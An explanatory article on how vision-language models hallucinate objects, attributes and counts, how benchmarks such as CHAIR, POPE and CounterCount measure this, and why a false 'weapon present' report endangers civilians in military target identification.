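# Hallucinated objects and attributes in vision-language models as a hazard in target identification

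## Vision-language models and the task of identifying a target

A vision-language model (VLM) is an artificial intelligence system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a street and the question "Is anyone carrying a weapon?", it replies in ordinary sentences and can also describe the person, the weapon and the truck parked behind them. The same model can read a chart, caption a holiday picture or compare two satellite images, because the user sets the task in words.

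VLMs sometimes report things that the image does not contain. Researchers call this error hallucination, and it includes invented objects, false details and wrong headcounts. It is much more serious in target identification than in a holiday caption, where it is a nuisance. Target identification is the work of deciding whether armed forces may lawfully attack a person or thing in view.

### How a VLM produces an answer

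Most current VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, as *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes.

The encoder is a neural network that divides the image into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the patch looks like. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, divided into patches of 14 by 14, produces a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 vectors. A rifle in a frame from a high-flying drone may take up only one or two of those patches. If the encoder fails to register the rifle, no later part of the system can recover it unless the image is cropped and encoded again at a larger size. Developers usually take an existing encoder, such as CLIP or SigLIP. According to *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder contains a relatively minor share of a VLM's parameters,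 the numbers set during training, so most of them are in the language model.

That language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector in its own format. Patch vectors do not fit this format, so the connector converts them. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a simple version, a small network called a projector that maps each patch vector separately into the space the language model uses for words. The system then joins the converted patches and the question in one sequence, and the language model processes the patches the same way it processes words. Some other designs pool neighbouring patches to shorten the sequence, which saves computation but can lose fine detail. Others feed the image in at several layers of the language model.

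Then the writing starts. The language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the system picks a token. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, treat each choice as a draw from a distribution that one can write as

p(y_t | v, x, y_<t)

where y_t is the token at step t, v is the image, x is the question and y_<t stands for all the tokens already written. The new token joins the sequence and the calculation runs again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

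Suppose, for example, that the answer so far reads "The man is holding a", and the model gives "rifle" a probability of 0.45, "shovel" 0.35 and "stick" 0.15. The system picks "rifle". That word is then part of the input to every later step, so the most likely continuations are things that people write about rifles, such as that the man has it slung over a shoulder. The finished sentence would read the same if "rifle" had scored 0.99, so a reader can't tell from it that "shovel" scored 0.35.

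The formula also shows that the image, v, is one of three inputs, and the calculation still runs without it. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* used this as a control, giving the same model the same text prompt without an image and measuring the net effect of providing images as the gain in accuracy over that blind score. A model can answer some questions about pictures correctly without seeing them, because it can guess from the question and general knowledge.

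Training does not fully close this gap. In those experiments, the encoder and the language model stay fixed, and training changes only the projector, using examples that each contain an image, a question and a correct answer. It adjusts the projector to make the words of the correct answer more probable, but does not separately check that an object named in the answer appears somewhere in the image. Developers of other models train more parts and add stages, but an objective of this kind still rewards the correct words regardless of how the model produces them.

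### How a VLM differs from an object detector

The older tool for finding things in military imagery is the object detector. It draws boxes on the image and gives each one a score and a label from a fixed list of categories, such as "vehicle, 0.91" or "person, 0.64". The software discards boxes that score below a threshold the user chooses. A detector built to find only tanks, trucks and people cannot report a rocket launcher.

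Detectors also make mistakes, and one may put a "tank" box around a shed. But the box shows an analyst where to look, and raising the confidence threshold removes the weaker boxes but also makes the detector miss some real tanks.

The US military already uses this kind of detection at scale in Maven, which began in 2017 as the Pentagon's flagship AI project. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the military, runs the imagery side of the programme. Brett Markham, the agency's deputy director, told a House subcommittee in March that NGA Maven produces millions of detections and has more than 30,000 active users, and that combatant commands in some cases report finding objects of interest in as much as 80 percent less time (Markham, 2026). That figure measures speed, not how many detections were correct. In *Confronting the Barriers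 to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) judges that computer vision models handle predefined categories of equipment and personnel reasonably well, but that harder distinctions, such as combatant from noncombatant or a working vehicle from a wrecked one, require more.

A VLM can name anything it has words for, rather than choosing from a fixed list, and it can relate one thing to another. Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described the difference in Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). He said that around 2019, a model given drone imagery would report that there were 20 people in the photo. A current system, he said, can add that none of them were there yesterday, that they are next to a vehicle with a certain range and that they have particular weapons near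 them, and it can almost write the first draft of the intelligence report.

Allen was describing what the technology can produce, not how often it is correct. The 2019 output contained one claim that could be false, the number of people. The newer output contains at least four, and an analyst has to check each against a different part of the image or against another image. Some VLMs can also mark where an object lies in the image, an ability known as visual grounding, but a written description may come without such a mark.

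As of late 2026, the extent to which militaries use VLMs to analyse images is only partly public. According to Steckler, Maven has recently added frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the United States used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, but they do not say whether those models analysed the imagery itself or only text about it. On drones, systems that combine vision and language are still largely limited to simulations and demonstrations, such as the prototype in *Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (2026). GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* finds that the larger models are still too slow for many fast-paced drone tasks.

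### What target identification requires

Military observers divide the visual part of the job into steps. Detection means noticing that something is there, such as a warm shape on a thermal image. Recognition means placing it in a class, such as a person rather than a goat, or a truck rather than a tank. Naming it more exactly, down to the model of vehicle or the object in a person's hands, requires still more detail, and therefore a better image or a shorter distance.

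Positive identification is the military requirement of reasonable certainty that an object is a lawful target before anyone attacks it. Even a sharp image of a pickup truck may not settle this, because whether the truck is a lawful target depends on who is using it and for what. The term is also used more loosely. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists better "positive ID" among the aims of the agency's computer vision work without defining it, and there it may mean little more than labeling an object correctly. The two senses are easy to confuse, but a system can be good at labeling objects while contributing nothing to establishing whether they are lawful targets.

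The legal background is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, anyone whose status is uncertain is presumed to be a civilian. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law restates this rule and adds the main exception to civilian protection: civilians who take a direct part in hostilities remain civilians but lose their protection for as long as they take part. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it.

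The exception for direct participation is hard to apply even with good information. The International Committee of the Red Cross has published guidance on what direct participation means, including the dilemma of whether someone can be a protected farmer by day and a targetable fighter at night. An observer watching from the air has little evidence beyond people's posture, movement, company and what they are carrying. Carrying a weapon does not prove participation, since guards, herders and householders carry them in many places where wars happen, but it is still among the strongest visible signs.

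This is why a false "weapon present" does particular damage. The presumption of civilian status applies when the person deciding is in doubt. If an officer receives a report that reads "three men, standing, hands not visible", the officer is in doubt and the men count as civilians. If the report reads "three men, one holding a rifle", much of that doubt is gone, and the men have lost a good part of their legal protection because of a phrase that nothing in the image supports. Missing a real rifle is also dangerous, because it may be pointed at troops, but that error leaves the presumption in place.

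Checking the image again would expose the error in many cases, and Article 57 seems to call for this where feasible, but it takes time. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers in the war with Hamas had 20 seconds to validate a target. Steckler cites an NGA official's figure that targeting processes in the US military rose from fewer than a hundred a day to 1,000 with computer vision, then to 5,000 after the language model Claude was added to Maven. At that pace, some reviewers may read only the text of a report.

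### Measuring how well an observer identifies targets

Comparing observers, human or machine, requires scoring two kinds of error separately. The hit rate H is the share of cases with a target in which the observer reports one. The false alarm rate F is the share of target-free cases in which the observer reports a target anyway. H alone means little, because an observer who answers "target" every time has a perfect hit rate but is useless.

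Signal detection theory, which grew up around problems such as reading radar screens, combines the two rates into a pair of more informative numbers. It assumes that every case gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target. The amounts vary, and they form one bell curve for target-free cases and another, further up the scale, for cases with a target. The observer reports a target whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

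d' = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the observer tells target from non-target, and at d' = 0 the answers have no relation to the truth. The criterion, c, measures how readily the observer reports a target. The observer leans towards "target" when c is negative and towards "no target" when it is positive.

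An observer with H = 0.90 and F = 0.20 has a d' of 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.1, and a c of −½(1.28 − 0.84), or about −0.2. This observer discriminates fairly well, with a slight lean towards "target". Suppose this observer and a more cautious one, with H = 0.80 and F = 0.10, both look at 1,000 people, of whom 50 are armed.

| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| False alarm rate F | 0.20 | 0.10 |
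| Sensitivity d' | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Criterion c | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Accuracy when half the cases are targets | 85% | 85% |
| Weapons found among 50 armed people | 45 | 40 |
| False weapon reports among 950 unarmed people | 190 | 95 |

Observers A and B are equally sensitive, and they are equally accurate on a test in which half the images contain a target. In the crowd of 1,000, A finds five more weapons than B but also wrongly reports weapons on 95 more unarmed people. Most weapon reports are false for both observers, about four in five for A and seven in ten for B, because unarmed people far outnumber armed ones. A false alarm rate that looks tolerable in a laboratory can therefore produce mostly false reports when targets are rare.

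The method has limits. If the two bell curves differ in width, d' changes when the cutoff moves, even though the observer's eyesight has not changed. A test that contains only images with weapons gives a hit rate but no false alarm rate, so it cannot be used to calculate d' or c. F also counts errors with different origins in the same way. An observer who mistakes a shovel for a rifle and one who reports a rifle on an empty stretch of road each add one false alarm.

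## What counts as a hallucinated object, attribute or count, and how it is measured

Calling a shovel a rifle is a different error from reporting a rifle on an empty road, and an invented scene helps distinguish them. In the scene, a drone photographs three men in everyday clothes beside a white van, which is parked with its doors closed. One of the men is holding a shovel. The picture otherwise shows only the road and a field.

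### Sorting false reports about one scene

An object hallucination is a report that an object is present when the image contains nothing of that kind. An attribute hallucination is a false report of a property of an object in the image, such as its colour, posture or markings. A count hallucination is a reported number of objects that differs from the number in the image. Misclassification means giving a real, visible object the wrong name.

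A report can also mislead when the model has described every object correctly. The model may draw a wrong conclusion about what people intend, or the image may be out of date.

| False report | What the image shows | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "A rifle is leaning against the van" | Nothing is leaning against the van | Object hallucination |
| "There is a rifle in the van" | A closed van | Object hallucination |
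| "The shovel is a rifle" | A shovel | Misclassification |
| "There are five men" | Three men | Count hallucination |
| "The men are in uniform" | Everyday clothes | Attribute hallucination |
| "The men are preparing an ambush" | Three men, a shovel and a van | Wrong inference about intent |
| "Three men are at the roadside now" | Three men, an hour ago | Correct description of an outdated image |

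The rifle in the van is the hardest to classify, because there might really be one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates intrinsic object hallucinations, which the image contradicts, from extrinsic ones, which nobody can verify from the image. If a model reports a rifle leaning against the van, the hallucination is intrinsic, since the photograph would show a rifle there. A reported rifle behind the van's closed doors is extrinsic, and the report would still have been a guess even if soldiers later opened the van and found one.

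In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) told their annotators to treat unverifiable claims of this kind as hallucinations, but not to mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", which the researchers consider desirable.

The outdated report would pass any test that compares the text with the image, and preventing the error would take a newer image rather than a better model. The ambush report would also pass many tests, because the men, the shovel and the van all exist. The mirage is at the other extreme, where the model confidently describes an image it was never given.

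### Where hallucination and misclassification blur

Suppose the model writes "one man is holding a rifle" and does not mention a shovel. It may have detected a long, thin shape in the man's hands and misnamed it, or it may have produced "rifle" regardless of the shovel, because that word often follows "one man is holding a" in text about war. The sentence is the same either way. If the model writes "one man is holding a shovel and another is holding a rifle", the case is clearer, because the shovel is named correctly and nothing in the image corresponds to the rifle.

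Researchers have not consistently distinguished object hallucination from visual misclassification. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) treated misclassification as one of the main causes of hallucination, not as a separate error. To tell the causes apart, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which model's predictions a captioning system's errors resembled. In one picture of a plate of food, the captioning system reported a fork that was not there. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's predictions included "fork", so the error probably came from the preceding words. This comparison only indicates a likely cause, and it requires access to more than the finished caption.

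Seth, Manocha and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models*, describe hallucination as the "misidentification or misclassification of visual objects". Mickus and colleagues instead used separate labels for inventions, which are not in the image, and mischaracterisations, which are in the image but wrongly described. Confusing the two labels was one of the main reasons annotators departed from the expected answers.

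The other categories overlap as well. If an image shows three men, "five men" could mean that the model added two with no basis in the image or mistook two shadows for men. Wrongly describing the men as in uniform is an attribute error, but wrongly describing them as wearing helmets adds objects.

Some military writing uses the word "hallucination" much more broadly. *Effects of AI Hallucinations on Military Systems* (Frunzeti, Tomoiagă and Coșereanu, 2025) lists false positives, false negatives and incorrect predictions as hallucinations, alongside fabricated information. Its example of a false positive is a threat detection system that flags a civilian vehicle as a military target. The vehicle exists, so under the narrower definitions this is a misclassification or a wrong inference. The paper also includes a system's failure to notice a camouflaged position, although the system has added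 nothing. Hallucination rates in this broad sense are not comparable with the scores below.

The distinction matters in practice because a closer or sharper image may settle whether a long object is a shovel or a rifle, but it may not stop a model from inventing a rifle again. If the model invented the rifle, an analyst who looks at the reported spot should find nothing there.

### CHAIR: how much of a description is invented

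Developers used to score captions mainly by comparing them with human-written captions. A caption could score well and still contain an invented object. In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, two systems captioned a photograph of a woman talking on a phone, and one put her on a bench that was not there. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a common similarity measure, and the one without it scored 0.54.

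Their alternative was CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two versions, and lower is better for both:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

The images come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have labelled 80 types of object. Software searches each caption for words that refer to those types, using a list of synonyms that, for example, converts "player" to "person". An object counts as real if the annotators labelled it or people mentioned it in their own captions of the same image.

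Suppose a model describes the invented scene like this: "Three men stand beside a white van. One is holding a shovel. A rifle and a backpack lie on the ground." The description mentions five objects (men, van, shovel, rifle, backpack), and two of them are not in the scene, so CHAIR_i is 2/5, or 40%. One of the three sentences contains a hallucinated object, so CHAIR_s is 33%. Later researchers often count whole captions instead of sentences, which would make CHAIR_s 100% here because the only caption contains a hallucinated object.

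This calculation assumes a list that includes rifles and shovels, but COCO's 80 types include neither. With the original list, CHAIR_i counts only the men, the van (as a kind of car or truck) and the backpack, and falls to 1/3. If the model had invented the rifle but not the backpack, it would have scored a perfect 0%.

CHAIR also checks only whether the objects named are present. If the first sentence read "Five men in uniform stand beside a white van", neither version of the score would change. If the model called the shovel a rifle, and rifles were on CHAIR's object list, the metric would count one more hallucinated object, because it does not match the word to the shovel in the man's hands.

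A model can lower its CHAIR_i score by writing less. "Some men by a van" scores 0%, even though it leaves out the shovel in the image. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in early VLMs in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. When asked for a brief description, InstructBLIP wrote 7.5 words on average and scored 2.5%, while mPLUG-Owl wrote 98.5 words and scored 30.2%. Small changes in the request also changed the score. LLaVA scored 10.5% when asked for "a short caption" and 18.8% when asked for "a brief description".

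CHAIR also penalises captions for naming objects without claiming that they are present. "No rifle is visible" and "possibly a rifle" both contain the word "rifle", so CHAIR counts a hallucinated rifle in each. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected such mentions from the captions of five VLMs and found that CHAIR counted between 46% and 54% of them as hallucinations, depending on the model. A developer could therefore improve a model's CHAIR score by training it not to hedge or report what is absent. This would harm target identification, where "no weapons visible" is among the most useful things a report can contain.

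In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioning systems on the standard COCO images. The systems hallucinated between 5.4% and 12.9% of the objects they mentioned, and between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions contained at least one hallucinated object. The newest comparable rates come from Hsu and colleagues, who had five models each describe 2,000 random COCO images in detail and counted only objects described as present. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, hallucinated 28.2% of these objects, and four newer open models hallucinated between 5.7% and 8.9%.

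The newer rates are similar to those from 2018, but they were measured on longer descriptions. The 2018 captions were single sentences of about nine words, while the newer models wrote up to 128 tokens. Errors tend to come later in a description, and longer descriptions also give more chances for error. At a rate of 7% per object, a description that names ten objects would contain at least one hallucinated object about half the time (1 − 0.93^10 = 0.52) if the errors were independent. They probably are not, because Rohrbach and colleagues observed that one hallucinated object can lead to another, such as a dog followed by a frisbee. The errors may therefore cluster in fewer descriptions.

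### POPE: asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid CHAIR's dependence on caption length and wording. It replaces the caption with questions such as "Is there a shovel in the image?" The standard test uses 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent.

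The absent objects come from one of three sources. The random version uses absent objects picked at random, the popular version uses those most common in the whole collection, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear together with the objects in the image.

For the invented scene, the three questions whose answer is "yes" would be about a man, a van and a shovel. The random version might add a toaster, a giraffe and a surfboard, and the popular version might add a chair, a bottle and a dog. In a collection of war photographs, the adversarial version might add a helmet, a sandbag and a rifle.

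Imagine a model that answers everything correctly except that it says "yes" to the rifle. Its accuracy is 6/6 on the random version and 5/6, or 83%, on the adversarial one. On the adversarial version its hit rate, which machine learning researchers call recall, is 3/3, and its false alarm rate is 1/3. Its precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, is 3/4. POPE's main score, F1, combines precision and recall:

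F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75 = 0.86

The choice of absent objects had a large effect on accuracy in the original tests. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in 2023, scored 88.7% on the random version, 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one. Its hit rate stayed at about 93% to 94%, so nearly all of the loss came from false alarms. Its false alarm rate, calculated from the published figures, rose from about 16% on the random version to about 45% on the adversarial one. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question on the popular and adversarial versions, which gave it a perfect hit rate and an F1 of 67% even though its answers carried no information.

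Mentioning fewer objects can improve a model's CHAIR score but not its POPE score, and POPE also provides a false alarm rate. In 2023, models' answers to POPE questions agreed well with what they wrote when not asked about specific objects. InstructBLIP, for example, denied the presence of 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. But POPE cannot detect a hallucinated object that its questions don't ask about, and those questions are unusually direct. Seth and colleagues describe a model that correctly denies that a person is present, then says where the person is when asked a question that assumes there is one.

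POPE also leaves out attributes and counts. *H-POPE* (2024) adds questions about attributes, including false attributes taken from something else in the picture. If one of the men wore a blue shirt, one such question would be "Is the van blue?"

### When the answer key is wrong

Both measures depend on human labels, which contain errors. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 images in the standard POPE test. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For questions whose official answer was "no", the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. In one image, the original annotators had labelled a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella, a mistake similar to taking a shovel for a rifle. They had also missed people in the background or behind glass.

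*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) finds that most label errors in Pascal VOC, another widely used image collection, are objects that nobody annotated, and that a substantial portion of the errors involve small objects. If a model correctly reports an unannotated object, the benchmark counts it as a hallucination. Annotators could easily miss a rifle in an image from a high-flying drone.

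Correcting the labels nearly doubled the number of false alarms for most models on the random version of POPE. It also moved InternVL2.5-26B from first to tenth of 17 models in average F1.

The corrected counts also show how a single score can hide the difference between sensitivity and criterion. Averaged over the three versions, PaliGemma2-3B reported 90.1% of the objects that were present and 2.9% of those that were absent, while InternVL2.5-26B-MPO reported 99.8% and 20.6%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d') is about 3.2 for PaliGemma and 3.7 for InternVL, so InternVL distinguishes present from absent objects at least as well. But its criterion is about −1.0, against +0.3 for PaliGemma, which means it answers "yes" much more readily, and it produces seven times as many false alarms. InternVL ranks last on F1, but F1 doesn't show that a stricter threshold might remove many of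 those false alarms.

Many of the models in the 2025 comparison exceeded 90% on both present and absent objects. Neuhaus and Hein conclude that POPE is close to saturated and that researchers need harder tests alongside it.

### What the benchmarks of 2026 add

Many hallucination benchmarks consist of errors from particular models and lose value as newer models replace those models. Mickus and colleagues tested whether people could write the errors instead. Their collection contains 1,600 human-written samples, most of them translations that people checked and corrected, and 18,400 answers from five open VLMs. Three annotators examined each sample, marked the exact words that were wrong, and classified each error as an invention, a mischaracterisation, misread text or a miscount.

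Annotators agreed with one another more often on the human-written samples than on the models' answers. The samples also worked as a substitute for real errors for comparing automatic judges, which are models that check other models' answers. The judges' scores on the human-written samples correlated with their scores on each model's answers at between 0.71 and 0.92, where 1 would be perfect. But the judging was weak, with Gemma 3 choosing a label that at least one annotator had also chosen for only 64% to 70% of the human-written samples. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks that rely on automatic judges, as several of the newest do. The collection measures how well hallucinations can be found and gives no hallucination rates for the GPT or Gemini models.

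*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is designed to diagnose why a model gives a wrong answer about an object. It has 124 scenes, made with an image generator, and ten yes/no questions per scene. Each scene contains one object that is out of place and lacks one that a viewer would expect, which the researchers edited out. A version of the roadside scene might have a birdcage next to the van and no wheel on the side facing the camera.

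The benchmark reports two special scores from 0 to 100, and higher is better for both. PerceptionAbility measures how often the model recognises the out-of-place object once the researchers have cropped the image around it:

PerceptionAbility = 100 − average percentage of misses in the two cropped views

PriorRobust measures whether the model keeps to what the image shows when the user contradicts the image. The researchers ask about each object four times, first neutrally and then after increasingly confident false hints, such as "I suspect", "I believe" and "I am certain" that the object is not there. They plot the error rate across the four steps and take the area under the line as a percentage of the largest possible area. If a model missed the birdcage in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of cases, that area would be 25%. They average the area for misses with the area for false alarms about the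 absent object, then subtract the result from 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 90.5% | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 97.6% | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 95.2% | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3% | 97.4% | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B (2023) | 28.6% | 40.9% | 89.1 | 8.4 |

InstructBLIP recognised the cropped objects about as well as GPT-5.2. The two models differ almost entirely in how they respond to a user who is wrong. Among the three commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy but the lowest precision. Roughly one in ten of its "yes" answers was false, compared with about one in 40 for GPT-5.2. The model with the best overall accuracy might therefore not be the safest choice for weapon reports.

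The name PriorRobust is a little misleading, because the pressure comes from a sentence the user types as well as from what the model learned to expect in training. The sample is also small. Each scene accounts for 0.8 percentage points, so GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ in PerceptionAbility by only one or two scenes. Wang and colleagues found the same trends when they repeated the procedure with 50 real photographs, so the trends are less likely to be caused by the artificial images.

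In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) used fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs to find the ones that make it fail. Before altering any inputs, they measured performance on 2,170 questions about images. Their main score, the Generic Hallucination Rate, is the share of answers that match a wrong answer annotators had listed in advance, as determined by either a text comparison program or a GPT model. The table shows the rates for unaltered questions about whether an object exists, what its attributes are and how objects relate to one another, such as whether a man is beside a van or inside it.

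| Model | Existence | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.0% | 21.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 21.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5% | 22.3% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% |

All five models made more errors about relations than about existence, and successive GPT-5 versions did not clearly improve. The existence scores move in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 questions, so a difference of one or two points means little. The larger gap between the GPT and Gemini models may partly reflect answer length, since Gemini's longer answers give the text comparison more to match. When Zhou and colleagues split the answers into separate claims and checked each one, Gemini did not appear substantially more prone to fabrication than GPT.

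The score can also miss hallucinations. An answer counts as free of hallucination if it matches none of the listed wrong answers, and annotators listed fewer than one per question on average. If the question were what the man by the van is holding, and the only listed wrong answer were "a rifle", the incorrect answer "a metal detector" might pass. The score agreed with human judgments in 74% of cases.

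The fuzzing then added irrelevant text, false claims from supposed authorities, busy backgrounds, duplicate views and lower image quality. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 28.2% to 34.2%. Those figures cover the whole benchmark, including questions about general knowledge and about when to refuse, so they do not show how much object hallucination alone increased. In one example that does concern an object, Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered that a picture contained no car, but reported one after the researchers changed the picture's style and the wording of the question.

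Errors are also common when a question involves several images. A model would need more than one image to report that the men "were not there yesterday", for example. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tested 29 models, which answered an average of 36.1% of questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 64.4% and GPT-5 63.1%, but both models date from 2025.

Figures for the newest models are available mainly for general visual skills. *Vision Evals* (2026), from the computer vision company Roboflow, was last updated on November 10 and includes a counting test. The score is the share of questions for which a model gives the correct number of objects, as judged by another model. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 90.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 86.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 86.0%, while the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 56.8%. Even the leading model failed to give the correct number about one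 time in ten, on ordinary images rather than ones made to contradict expectations, such as a picture of a dog with five legs.

The two Gemini 4 models scored 93.8% at naming a specific thing in an image, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 96.9% and Kimi K2.6 scored 78.1%. That test covers only things that are present, so it does not measure how often the models would name something that is absent. The counting score also does not distinguish overcounts from undercounts. For the men by the van, "two" and "five" would each count as one error, although only "five" adds people who do not exist.

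## Why expectation overrides what the image shows

If a model is shown a picture of a dog with five legs and answers "four", there are two possible explanations, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which is right. The model's encoder may have missed the fifth leg or registered it too weakly for the language model to use. Or the information may have reached the language model, which produced "four" anyway because dogs nearly always have four legs. Researchers use the term "language prior" for the answer a model would favor before using the image, since the model learns it mostly from text. They use "prior override" for cases where the model gives that answer even though the image shows a different one.

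In the case of the man with the shovel, a sharper image should help if the model failed to detect the shovel, but it may change nothing if the model detected the shovel and expectation overrode it.

### Familiar things with a part added or removed

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things and asked models to count the altered part. Their benchmark, VLMBias, contains animals with an extra leg, altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, optical illusions, and invented grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. The wording of the questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", does not suggest an answer.

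Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the counterfactual images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the wrong answer that the researchers had predicted. Yes/no questions about optical illusions raised the average accuracy, because the models scored 51% on them, no better than guessing. On the other six kinds of image they averaged about 11%, and on animal legs they scored 2%.

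No model could have learned about the invented grids in training. In each grid, the number of dots or tally marks per cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. So an expectation can also come from the rest of the image. A model might likewise report a rifle on the one unarmed man in an armed group, but this is a guess, since the benchmark contains no such scene.

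Vo and colleagues then removed the backgrounds, which took away much of the context but left the stripes or legs in place. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. This is consistent with expectation overriding the image, because the features to be counted had not changed, but it does not prove it, since an image without a background is also easier to see. Roughly half of the answers that no longer matched the expectation were still wrong.

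There is little evidence on how later models perform on VLMBias. Vo and colleagues report similarly poor and biased behaviour from GPT-5 and Grok-4. In *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, Batra (2025) gave that model four pictures in the same style, and it answered correctly on all four. But Batra had drawn the pictures from simple shapes, and the one of a six-legged cat had the words "Count carefully!" written on it, so these four answers are weak evidence of how the model would do on realistic images.

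*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a similar benchmark that better represents the models of 2026. It has 554 pairs of images, each with a normal picture and a version with an unusual number of ears, wheels, legs or other parts. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose from four possible counts with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, below the open model Gemma 4 31B at 64.6%.

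People scored 97.5% on the altered images, but that figure is a majority vote among 25 people per image, so a typical individual probably did somewhat worse. In the VLMBias study, people working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%.

In CounterCount, 77% of the models' wrong answers on altered images were the usual count for that subject. Alzahrani and colleagues take this as a sign of bias, because a model that simply counted badly would spread its errors over several numbers. I doubt this pattern is strong evidence of bias for images with added parts, because a model that failed to see a dog's fifth leg would also answer "four".

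Removing parts gives stronger evidence of expectation than adding them. The models gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time when the researchers removed a part, for example by giving a four-legged animal three legs, and 22% to 36% of the time when the researchers added parts. A model that only failed to see things would count too few legs, so the extra leg in the count must have come from expectation. This result is the closest to a hallucinated object, because the models reported something usual that the image did not contain.

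The expectation seems to start when the model recognises the subject in the picture. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

### Does the evidence reach the language model?

A more direct test is to look for the right answer inside the model. Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the output of vision encoders. It counted the legs correctly 95.26% of the time, so the output contained the information needed to count them. However, the companies behind the five tested models do not release their encoders, so the probe must have used those of other models. A probe is also trained specifically for this task, and it may extract information that a language model cannot use.

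Ren and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5's CLIP image encoder without training anything. They took the POPE questions (with randomly chosen absent objects) that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and gave the images to the encoder alone. CLIP also has a matching text encoder, so one can measure how closely an image fits a phrase such as "A photo of a dog". This comparison correctly identified whether the object was present in 83% of the cases where the full model had failed.

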